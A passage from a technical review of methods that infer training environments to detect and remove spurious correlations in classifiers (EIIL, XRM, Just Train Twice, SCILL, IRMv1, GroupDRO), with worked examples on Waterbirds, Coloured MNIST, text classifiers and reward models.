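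The paper's visual evidence is also mixed. Its CelebA heatmaps do not show that the corrected model stopped using gender. The label in that task is hair colour, but the heatmaps highlight hair for the ordinary model and the face for the corrected one. The paper presents this change as the removal of a bias.

### Fragile predictions and early mistakes

In the blur test that Kumar published in August 2026, a prediction that changes when the image is blurred is a sign of memorisation. The blur extends over about a tenth of the image's width. The test needs neither group labels nor a stopping point. Kumar's preliminary experiments suggest that the signal is weaker before training converges, so the test may work best after convergence, when methods based on training mistakes fail.

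Retraining with the flagged images did not match retraining with the true groups on Waterbirds because many of the flagged birds were on the usual background for their class. Based on the published rates, about 39 of the 76 flagged waterbirds were on land, but only about 130 of the 385 flagged landbirds were on water. Weighting the flagged and unflagged images of each class equally raised the share of birds on the unusual background from 5% to roughly 26% among waterbirds and 18% among landbirds, whereas weighting the true groups equally would raise it to 50%. Accuracy on landbirds on water therefore rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% for the true groups.

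Neural classification trees, the method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026), use early mistakes to form groups but keep those groups in the model. A network first trains for one to three passes over the data. Within each class, the examples it classifies correctly go to an easy branch and the ones it misclassifies go to a hard branch. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch, and can split the branches again. It can therefore assign a new image to a group without the image's label.

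On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of landbirds on water, while the easy one kept 92% of landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The method uses no group labels, even for tuning, and selects settings by the worst accuracy among the groups it infers. That accuracy correlated closely with true worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (a rank correlation of 0.87), but less so on a version of MNIST where the digit 8 is rare (0.43). The network learned many of the 8s immediately, so its mistakes did not isolate them.

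Class imbalance can also contaminate the hard branches. If the Waterbirds rates held on the training set, the hard landbird branch would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land.

### Wrong labels and ordinary difficulty

Mislabelled images can also produce all of these signals. If a landbird on land is labelled as a waterbird, a good classifier will confidently predict landbird, just as a classifier that relies on the background does for a real waterbird on land. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats their confident held-out mistakes as a sign of wrong labels.

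Even a small rate of labelling errors matters because exceptions are rare. If 5% of Waterbirds labels were wrong at random, about 228 of the 4,555 birds on their usual background would be mislabelled. A background classifier's predictions would disagree with the labels of these birds and of 228 of the 240 real exceptions, so about half of its apparent mistakes would be labelling errors.

When Bao and Barzilay gave 10% or 20% of MNIST images wrong labels, Learning to Split put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the test part. They suggest using the method to detect label noise, and warn that when labels are noisy, maximising accuracy on the worst part would force a model to memorise the errors. GroupDRO carries the same risk with any partition that isolates mislabelled images.

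Some correctly labelled images are difficult for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues examined XRM's split of PACS, which contains drawings, paintings and photographs of seven kinds of object. They left out the photographs and found that the split followed difficulty, which only sometimes coincided with style. The split put 97% of the painted houses in one environment and all the sketched ones in the other, but it put every dog in the same environment. Training on these environments still gave a worst-case accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 77.7% for human-defined environments and 71.6% for random ones. A partition can therefore help training even if it doesn't match any feature a person could name.

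The table compares the methods that have published running times or details of how they work. The running times come from different hardware and include different steps, so they are only rough guides.

| Method | Evidence of a shortcut | Labels needed besides the class | Cost | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict then Interpolate | Mistakes by a classifier from another environment | Environment labels | One classifier per environment, then the final model | Wrong labels; images that are hard in every environment |
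| XRM | Mistakes by a twin that did not train on the image | None | 10 minutes on Waterbirds, before the final training | Wrong labels; hard but ordinary images; an invariant feature that is easy to learn |
| Learning to Split | A large drop in accuracy from one part to the other | None | About 20 hours on Waterbirds, before the final training | Wrong labels; an unsuitable size ratio; data with no exceptions at all |
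| NSF | Features closer to another class's average | None, but balanced validation data may help | Seconds after ordinary training | Weak shortcuts; wrong labels; images that resemble another class |
| Blur test | A prediction that changes when the image is blurred | None | Two predictions per image after ordinary training | Ordinary images that depend on fine detail; memorised wrong labels |
| Neural classification trees | Mistakes early in training | None | 28 minutes on Waterbirds, including the final model | Exceptions that are easy to learn; large class imbalance; wrong labels |

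## Reading the partition and confirming it by retraining

Every method described so far assigns each training example to an environment. The output contains no feature names, so someone has to work out what the examples in one environment share. Their answer is a hypothesis, and the usual test is to retrain a model on the partition and see whether it stops relying on the suspected feature.

### Comparing known attributes

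If the dataset records attributes such as background, camera or sex, one can compare how common each attribute is in the two environments. It is essential to do this separately for each class. Under the colour-agreement split of Coloured MNIST, red images make up half of both environments, so a comparison over all images finds no difference in colour. Within each class, the difference is as large as it can be:

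| Share of images | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Red, among all images | 50% | 50% |
| Red, among images with label 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Red, among images with label 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Digits 5–9, among images with label 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Digits 5–9, among images with label 0 | 25% | 25% |

The difference in colour has opposite signs in the two classes, which is typical of a shortcut. If an attribute is more common among the mistakes in both classes, as blur might be, a more likely explanation is that examples with it are harder to classify.

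Comparing within classes also works when the partition is imperfect. In *Just Train Twice*, more than half of the Waterbirds images that the first network misclassified show a bird on its usual background. But about 26% of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, compared with 0.8% of the correctly classified ones. Among landbirds, about 95% of the misclassified ones are on water, compared with 3% of the correctly classified ones.

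Creager and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the partition that EIIL found on Waterbirds. EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same environment. They used background labels only to plot the result, not in the search. They suggest that such plots could help find groups on which a model performs badly, but leave this to future work.

A dataset with many recorded attributes will produce some differences by chance. With 40 attributes and two classes there are 80 comparisons, of which about four would pass a 5% significance test even if none of the attributes mattered. A simple precaution is to choose the candidate attribute on half of the examples and test it on the other half.

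### Looking at examples

If the records don't include the relevant attribute, someone has to look at the images. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with no environment labels. They ran XRM and displayed randomly selected planes and deer from each environment. The correctly classified planes were in blue skies and the correctly classified deer were on green landscapes, while the misclassified images were less typical. They concluded that background colour was a spurious feature for these two classes.

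This reading is plausible, but a few images are weak evidence for it. A photograph with an unusual background may also have an unusual viewpoint or crop, and any of these could have caused the mistake. One could test the reading by measuring the average colour near the edges of every image and comparing it within each class.

A small sample can also miss the feature. If 26% of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, there is about a 5% chance that ten of them, picked at random, will all be on water. It helps to view many images of one class from both environments side by side, write down a rule, and check how often the rule correctly predicts the environment of images the viewer hasn't seen. For the ideal Coloured MNIST partition, the rule "the colour matches the label" is right every time.

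### Calibration curves

Calibration curves show whether a given score corresponds to the same fraction of positives in both environments. Plotting them for the reference model on its own optimal partition gives no information about the feature, because that partition separates the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. At any score above 0.5, the correctly classified examples are all positive and the misclassified ones are all negative, whichever feature caused the mistakes. The curves are more useful for a retrained model, with the data grouped by the suspected attribute.

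Creager and colleagues plotted such curves for Adult-Confounded, a modified version of the Adult income data. They resampled people so that high income depended much more strongly on demographic group than in the original data, then reversed the relation in the test set:

| Group | High earners in the original training data | In the modified training data | In the modified test data |
|---|---|---|---|
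| Non-Black men | 31% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% | 6% | 94% |

Race adds nothing here once sex is known. A rule that predicts high income for every man and low income for every woman is right 94% of the time in training and 6% at test.

The comparison method was adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), in which a second network learns to give more weight to examples on which the main network performs badly. On the training data, the ARL model's calibration curves differed noticeably between the four demographic groups. The model retrained with EIIL had similar curves in the two inferred environments, as IRMv1 is designed to ensure. Its curves for the four groups were still noisy, but they were closer together than ARL's. Neither method used the group labels in training, so this agreement across groups is evidence that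 the inferred environments captured something related to sex. The EIIL model was also better calibrated on the test set as a whole.

### Retraining on the partition

If the hypothesis about the feature is right, a model trained to be invariant across the partition should do better than an ordinary one where the suspected correlation is reversed. It should also lose some accuracy where the correlation holds. Creager and colleagues found both effects on Coloured MNIST, averaged over ten runs:

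| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRMv1 with the supplied environments | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| IRMv1 with the inferred environments | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Ideal shape classifier | 75% | 75% |

The greyscale model is a useful benchmark because it cannot use colour. The model trained on the inferred environments came within about four points of it and beat the one trained on the supplied environments by 2.9 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. That advantage is probably real but much smaller than the advantage over ERM.

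These figures depend on favourable settings. Creager and colleagues used the default IRMv1 settings of Arjovsky and colleagues. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose those settings with the help of test accuracy. In that paper's own runs with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the test set, but the model with the best training objective did notably worse than a predictor that always outputs zero.

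Waterbirds has no reversed test set, so the relevant figure is the accuracy on the worst group:

| Training method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| GroupDRO with the inferred environments | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| GroupDRO with the true groups | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The inferred environments closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO with the true groups, but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. However, the settings were chosen using validation data with group labels, and without such labels the figure falls to 64.5%.

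On Adult-Confounded, where the final method was again IRMv1, test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for ARL and 78.8% for EIIL. Creager and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy. They acknowledge that this makes all three figures optimistic, but consider the ranking fair because every method had the same number of attempts.

### Separating the partition from the penalty

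An improvement after retraining could come from the partition, from the IRMv1 penalty or from both. Creager and colleagues tested this on Adult-Confounded by removing one ingredient at a time:

| Partition | IRMv1 penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 94.7% | 17.6% |
| Worst-case | No | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| Worst-case | Yes | 68.7% | 79.8% |

(The last row comes from a separate set of runs, so it differs slightly from the 78.8% above.)

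With random environments, the training accuracy almost exactly matches that of the rule based on sex. This is expected, because a random split creates no instability for the penalty to detect.

The worst-case partition helps a lot even without the penalty because IRMv1 gives each environment the same total weight, whatever its size, so an example in a small environment counts for more. On Coloured MNIST, if the two sides of the colour-agreement split have equal weight, colour matches the label in exactly half of the weighted data and so no longer predicts it, while shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. Ordinary training on the weighted data would then produce a model that relies on shape.

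Most of the improvement on Adult-Confounded therefore seems to come from the change in weights. Test accuracy rose from 31.1% with ERM to 69.2% with the partition alone, and the penalty added about ten points. So for diagnosis, one can test a partition by reweighting alone, which avoids some of the problems with IRMv1 described below. The random partition is still a useful control for any method because it shows how much the method changes the model when the environments carry no information.

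### Improvements with a different cause

A model can score high on reversed data and still rely on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues also ran Learning from Failure on Coloured MNIST with its default q = 0.7, and it reached 15.0% accuracy in training and 90.0% at test. The test accuracy is above the 75% ceiling for a shape classifier because the network had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicated. The same method with q close to zero reached 96.6% in training and 30.6% at test.

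The reversal probably happened because the mismatched images had too much weight. Learning from Failure weights each example by how its loss under the biased network compares with its loss under the network being debiased. If the biased network follows colour closely, the matching images have almost no loss and therefore almost no weight. If each mismatched image counts w times as much as a matching one, predicting the opposite of what colour indicates gives an accuracy of 0.15w/(0.85 + 0.15w) on the weighted training data. This exceeds the 75% available from shape once w is greater than 17.

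A test set with no relation between colour and label would expose such a model:

| Rule | Training data | Reversed colour | Random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| Oppose colour | 15% | 90% | 50% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On real data, nobody knows the highest accuracy a model can reach using the invariant feature alone, so it is safer to measure accuracy both where the correlation holds and where it is reversed.

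The same check would be useful for the Adult-Confounded result. In the ablation, the EIIL model was 11 points more accurate on the reversed test data than on the training data. It may have learned to use sex slightly, in the opposite direction to the training correlation. But Adult has about twice as many men as women, so reversing the correlation also lowers the share of high earners from about 65% in training to 35% at test. A model that ignores sex but recognises low earners better than high earners would show a similar increase in accuracy. Measuring accuracy for each combination of sex and income would help separate the two explanations.

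CivilComments shows a different problem. The constant reference model split the comments by class alone, so the partition had no information about identity beyond what the class label provides, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. GroupDRO with environments based on whether a comment mentioned any of eight identity groups reached 69.8%. The class split therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from identity labels, which means that higher accuracy alone doesn't show that environment inference found the identity groups.

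GroupDRO with the class labels as environments is therefore a necessary control. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments without group labels, this control raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 14 points on CelebA but made almost no difference on Waterbirds or CivilComments. The benefit of grouping by class also depends on the training set-up.

### When retraining fails

Even when a partition isolates the spurious feature, the retrained model may still depend on it because the final training method can fail. IRMv1 in particular has several known weaknesses.

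**Too few environments.** *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with two kinds of features, both with Gaussian noise. Some have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of the others, called environmental features, varies across environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the model is linear, invariant risk minimisation needs more environments than there are environmental features. Otherwise, it can prefer a predictor that uses environmental features, because they reduce the average loss without violating the invariance constraint.

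This can happen with only two environments and two environmental features. Suppose both features have noise of variance 1. For positive examples, their means are 1 and 2 in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the features has mean 3 for positives and −3 for negatives in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments, and the constraint does not exclude it. That classifier fails in a new environment where both features reverse their relation to the label.

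EIIL produces two environments, so under these assumptions its guarantee covers only one environmental feature. Colour in Coloured MNIST is close to this case, but the background of a photograph probably involves many features.

Even many training environments may not be enough to make a non-linear model rely only on invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ERM model everywhere else. Its training penalty is almost the same as that of the ideal predictor, which uses only invariant features everywhere. In their simplified theorem, with 100 environmental features and one choice of constants, the two predictors differ on fewer than four training examples in a million. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every example, and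 if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost all of them.

This theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but training does not always find it, as the successful results on Coloured MNIST show. Because such a predictor can exist, a low penalty on the training data is not enough to show that a network has become invariant, which is why the reversed test matters.

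**A penalty that checks too little.** *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can increase reliance on colour. The example uses the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, with labels of −1 and 1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is therefore the better feature in both. The outputs below are for images whose shape indicates label 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

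| Method | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Loss when colour is 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an extremely large penalty weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Colour affects the IRMv1 predictor's output more than ERM's because the IRMv1 penalty uses only one derivative per environment. When colour and shape agree, the correct average label is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so the predictor's output of 0.96 is slightly too high. When they disagree, the correct averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its output of 0.29 is too low. The two errors cancel in each environment's derivative, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor violates the environment invariance constraint. The same kind of cancellation gives the split by label a penalty of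 zero.

All three predictors choose a class by shape, so each is 90% accurate however colour changes, and the damage appears only in the loss. When the same researchers trained ordinary networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the effect was weaker than the theory predicts. The effect was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

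Adding more environments with similar colour error rates does not fix the problem. IRMv1 chooses the correct predictor in this example only if the average colour error across environments is between roughly 29% and 71%. An exact colour-agreement split has error rates of 0% and 100%, which average 50%, so it would avoid the failure. However, an ERM reference would lead the search to split by shape agreement instead, as in the experiment with few flipped labels, so the reference would have to be deliberately biased towards colour.

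Another weakness of the penalty is that a zero gradient can indicate a maximum of the loss instead of a minimum, as Lai and Wang (2024) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. This cannot happen when the classifier is a single multiplier and the loss is cross-entropy, because the loss is then convex in the multiplier, but it can happen with more complex classifiers.

**Sampling noise.** Real environments never satisfy an invariance condition exactly, even if the underlying relation is the same in all of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* simulates this with three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. When these rates change by at most half a percentage point, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the gradient condition in all three environments. A very large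 penalty can therefore remove useful features along with the shortcut.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* explains why changes in class proportions are a problem for invariant risk minimisation when the label produces the features. Even if each class's features have the same distribution in every environment, the probability of a class given the features depends on how common that class is. Invariant risk minimisation then penalises a feature whose causal relation to the label is stable.

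Inferred partitions often have this problem. In the Waterbirds partition from *Just Train Twice*, about 72% of the misclassified birds are waterbirds, compared with 20% of the correctly classified ones. A classifier that uses only the bird's features would therefore need different outputs in the two environments, unless it could classify every bird with certainty. Weighting the classes equally within each environment before applying IRMv1 should reduce the problem.

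*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets with supplied environments, training 45,900 networks in total. It concluded that carefully implemented ERM was state of the art across all the datasets. On four of them, ERM scored 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best earlier results the paper found. Invariant training therefore often fails to beat ERM, even when people have defined the environments.

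The comparison is only partly relevant to shortcuts. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the environments in every dataset except Coloured MNIST change how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. An invariance penalty has little to correct in such data.

They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A common rule is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On Coloured MNIST, this rule would select a colour classifier with 85% accuracy over a shape classifier with 75%, even though the shape classifier is the result of successful retraining.

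When retraining fails, the suspected feature is therefore worth testing directly, without relying on IRMv1 or GroupDRO, before the diagnosis is rejected. One test is to recolour an image or replace its background and see whether the original model's prediction changes. Another is to remove the feature from the training data, as in the greyscale experiment.

### Text classifiers and reward models

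The results on text are more encouraging. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRMv1 on three datasets, each with three kinds of shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test set. ERM reached 11.7% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 67.2%. Across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRMv1 improved accuracy by between 6.9 and 58.1 points on test sets where the shortcut was reversed, and reduced it by between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training set.

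The same study used a natural shortcut, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test set reversed the association. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. IRMv1 improved accuracy for every pair, but accuracy for attorneys and paralegals was only 47.1%.

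These results are compatible with the theoretical failures. The researchers built the environments themselves so that a known shortcut varied between them, kept the class proportions fixed, and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. They warn that models with more trainable parameters may behave differently. The results show that IRMv1 can work on text when the environments have the right contrast, but the researchers did not test whether environment inference would find those environments.

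An experiment with film reviews shows how an average can hide a successful retraining. The researchers inserted the name of one actor mainly into positive reviews and another mainly into negative ones. They then tested each review without a name, with the name that agreed with its label, and with the name that contradicted it:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
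| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Overall test accuracy | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but the gap between the two kinds of inserted name shrank from 29.6 points to 5.5, so the model had become much less sensitive to them. Some of the apparent improvement may come from effects in the two classes cancelling out. With a penalty weight of 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than ERM, but the model remained more sensitive to the names. The researchers suggest that real names are harder to ignore without losing accuracy because they already carry meaning from the language model's original training.

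Similar problems occur in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which the model must pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which belong to the same category. If every training example has four fruits, the rule "choose the item that is not a fruit" works perfectly, but it fails when the four similar items are vegetables. A reward model trained only on the original category often did no better than chance (20%) on new ones. The paper's method, which also used unlabelled examples from the new category, learned the intended rule. The researchers specified the two domains in advance rather than inferring them.

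*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the invariance requirement to features such as length and style, which should not affect the reward if the content is equally good. It separates the model's internal representation into parts that should affect the reward and parts that should not, which addresses the same kind of shortcut without dividing the training examples into environments.

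## When the data contain more than one spurious feature

Coloured MNIST has only one shortcut, so a single split by whether colour agrees with the label exposes everything a model should ignore. Photographs often have several, such as a background, a watermark and an object that tends to appear next to the target. A split into two environments can then expose one shortcut while making another look invariant. Chen, Xiong and colleagues worked out conditions that the groups must satisfy to prevent this in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022).

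### A worked example

Suppose each digit image also has a small black patch, usually in the top left corner for label 1 and the bottom right corner for label 0. The labels are balanced, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the patch 80% and shape 75%, and the three features are independent given the label. A reference model that follows colour is wrong exactly when colour disagrees with the label. The search separates its mistakes from its correct predictions, which gives these environments for 10,000 images:

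| | Colour agrees with label (9,000) | Colour disagrees (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch agrees with label | 7,200 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Shape agrees with label | 6,750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

The patch is equally reliable in both environments, because whether the colour matches the label is independent of whether the patch does. A classifier that uses only the patch therefore has a group sufficiency gap of 0, the same as a shape classifier. Comparing the environments would identify only colour as spurious.

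Retraining on this partition stops the model from relying on colour but makes it worse in one respect, because it now relies on the patch. The most accurate model that satisfies the invariance constraint uses both patch and shape. The patch contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds and shape contributes ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the model follows the patch whenever the two conflict. It passes the reversed-colour test with 80% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 50% on data where the patch is unrelated to the label.

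A reference that uses more features does not solve the problem. In the most accurate model of the pooled data, patch and shape together outweigh colour (1.39 + 1.10 against 2.20), so the prediction is a majority vote of the three features. Its mistakes look quite different:

| Share agreeing with the label | Correct predictions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 93% | 53% |
| Patch | 85% | 24% |
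| Shape | 80% | 18% |

This split shows that the patch is unstable, but it also makes shape look unstable, slightly more so than the patch. The ideal reference model would use every shortcut and no invariant feature.

### Falsity exposure

Chen and colleagues call their first condition falsity exposure. Let h be any function of the spurious features X_sp, such as the patch alone, and let g and g′ be any two of the inferred groups. The condition is:

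$$\text{if } P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}),g')\ \text{for all } g,g',\ \text{then } P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}))=P(Y)$$

The condition requires that if spurious information predicts the label, its relation to the label must not be the same in every group. The colour-agreement split violates this condition in the worked example, because the patch predicts the label equally well in both groups. The split satisfies the condition in ordinary Coloured MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature and its relation to the label reverses between the groups.

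If the condition fails, the best model under the invariance constraint uses h as well as the invariant features X_inv. The proof relies on the two kinds of feature being independent given the label, and on the groups depending only on the spurious features and the label. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x_{inv},h,g)\ \propto\ P(x_{inv}\mid y)\,P(y\mid h,g)$$

Under these assumptions, the first factor is the same in every group. The second is also the same because h has a stable relation to the label. A model that uses both therefore satisfies the constraint. Since h also carries information about the label, including it lowers the average loss, and nothing in the training objective favors discarding it.

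The independence assumption holds by construction for the digits but is less plausible for natural photographs. If ducks are mostly photographed on lakes and gulls on coasts, the background depends on the species and not only on the class "waterbird". Chen and colleagues show that when the features are linked in other ways, the relation between the invariant features and the label may not hold within the inferred groups. The assumption about how the groups arise can also fail, as it does for the majority-vote reference, whose mistakes depend partly on shape.

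Zhou and colleagues give a related condition for a Gaussian model, which leads to a limit similar to the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found. The differences between environments must together cover every direction in which the spurious features can vary, and two environments cannot do this for two independent shortcuts. With too few environments, recovery is possible only if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

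### Label balance

The second condition is that the classes occur in the same proportions in every group:

$$\frac{P(Y=y\mid g)}{P(Y=y'\mid g)}=\frac{P(Y=y\mid g')}{P(Y=y'\mid g')}$$

This applies to any two labels that occur in both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that if it fails, a model that satisfies the invariance constraint cannot be free of the spurious features. To see why, take a model whose score f depends only on invariant features. Given the label, its scores have the same distribution in every group, so the odds of label 0 in group g are

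$$\frac{P(Y=0\mid f,g)}{P(Y=1\mid f,g)}=\frac{P(f\mid Y=0)}{P(f\mid Y=1)}\cdot\frac{P(Y=0\mid g)}{P(Y=1\mid g)}$$

Only the second factor varies between groups, but that is enough for even this model to violate the constraint.

The groups that EIIL inferred on the MultiNLI language task had this problem. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a certain score is three times as likely for an example with label 0 as for one with label 1. Among examples with these two labels that get this score, 90% have label 0 in the first group and 34% in the second, even though the model uses no shortcut. The digit example avoids this problem because its symmetry puts equal numbers of both labels in each environment.

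The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. As written, they even allow the useless split by label alone. This split satisfies label balance because no two labels occur in both groups, so there is nothing to compare. It also satisfies falsity exposure because no function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in both groups.

### SCILL

Chen and colleagues' remedy is SCILL (spurious-correlation-strata invariant learning with label-balancing). EIIL looks for groups in which the reference model's score has as different a meaning as possible, whereas SCILL looks for groups in which the score no longer predicts the label. It starts with all the training examples in one group and compares the reference's log-odds for the two labels with a t-test. If the t-statistic exceeds a threshold (10 in the main experiments), it cuts the group at the median score and tests each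 half in the same way. The final groups are called strata. SCILL then gives each example the weight

$$w^g(y)=\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid g)}$$

so that every stratum has the same class proportions, and trains with an invariance penalty such as IRMv1.

In the worked example, an ideal reference that uses colour and patch but not shape has four scores, one for each combination:

| Label indicated by colour, patch | Images with label 1 | Images with label 0 | Weight for label 1 | Weight for label 0 |
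|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3,600 | 100 | 0.51 | 18.5 |
| 1, 0 | 900 | 400 | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| 0, 1 | 400 | 900 | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0 | 100 | 3,600 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

After weighting, each label has half the weight in every row, so neither colour nor patch predicts the label, while shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. But 200 images receive 37% of the total weight, so any labelling errors among them would have a large effect.

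Chen and colleagues prove that SCILL removes the spurious features if the reference depends only on those features and predicts the label as well as they allow. A reference that uses colour alone does not meet the second requirement. It produces only two strata, and the patch still predicts the label with 80% accuracy after the weighting. If the reference also uses shape, it breaks the first requirement, and its strata remove some of the information in shape.

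### The digit and HANS experiments

Chen and colleagues' digit dataset resembles the worked example, but the patch agrees with the label 70% of the time instead of 80%. Colour and patch are unrelated to the label in the test set, so a classifier that follows either one scores 50%, while a classifier that uses shape scores 75%. Chen and colleagues also trained language models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which heavy word overlap no longer indicates that one sentence follows from the other.

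The results depend strongly on how one selects the final model. In-distribution selection uses held-out data like the training set. Test-distribution selection uses labelled data like the test set, which is rarely available in practice. A third rule assigns held-out training examples to the inferred groups and weights them in the same way as the training data. All the figures for EIIL and SCILL below use the IRMv1 penalty:

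| Test | Selection rule | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | In-distribution | 50.6% | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| Digits | Inferred groups | – | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| Digits | Test-distribution | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| HANS | In-distribution | 64.9% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| HANS | Inferred groups | – | 65.4% | 69.8% |
| HANS | Test-distribution | 64.9% | 66.4% | 68.7% |

With in-distribution selection, the chosen EIIL model was 90.2% accurate on validation digits, so it was probably still relying on colour. SCILL's advantage on the digits shrinks from 12 points to 4 when both methods can use data from the test distribution.

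The HANS results are weaker evidence. The reference classifier used hand-chosen features such as word overlap, so people had already identified the shortcut. Two simpler methods used the same reference to adjust the training objective without forming groups. With in-distribution selection, they reached 69.2% and 69.1%, about the same as SCILL.

Chen and colleagues also varied the groups and the weights on the digits. These figures use the IRMv1 penalty and test-distribution selection:

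| Groups | Class weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact split by the stronger shortcut | None needed | 63.9% |
| Strata from an exact shortcut predictor | Correct | 70.2% |
| Strata from an exact shortcut predictor | Estimated share of label 0 halved | 59.4% |
| Strata from the ERM reference | Correct | 67.5% |
| Strata from the ERM reference | None | 53.5% |

The weights are essential to SCILL, but they are not enough to fix EIIL's groups. On HANS, EIIL's accuracy was lower with the weights than without them, at 63.9% with both in-distribution and test-distribution selection. SCILL can also be sensitive to the rule that forms the strata. On the digits, lowering the t-test threshold from 10 to 5 increased the number of strata from 9 to 15 and reduced accuracy to 58.8% with test-distribution selection. The number of strata alone does not explain the drop, because a rule based on p-values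 produced 23 strata and still reached 66.8%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between 63.9% and 70.2% to falsity exposure, but the theory alone does not predict a loss of accuracy in this case. When the patch is 70% accurate and the shape is 75% accurate, the ideal model still follows the shape whenever the two conflict, so the patch changes only its confidence. The networks probably lost accuracy because a patch in a fixed position is easier to learn than the shape of a digit. The theory does predict a loss when the patch is 80% accurate, as in the worked example.

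### Reducing one shortcut and strengthening another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested the problem on more realistic images. In their UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell urban cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. The background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's class in 95% of training images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops, relative to data like the training set, when one or both do not match:

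| Training method | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| EIIL, reference trained for one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, reference trained for two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

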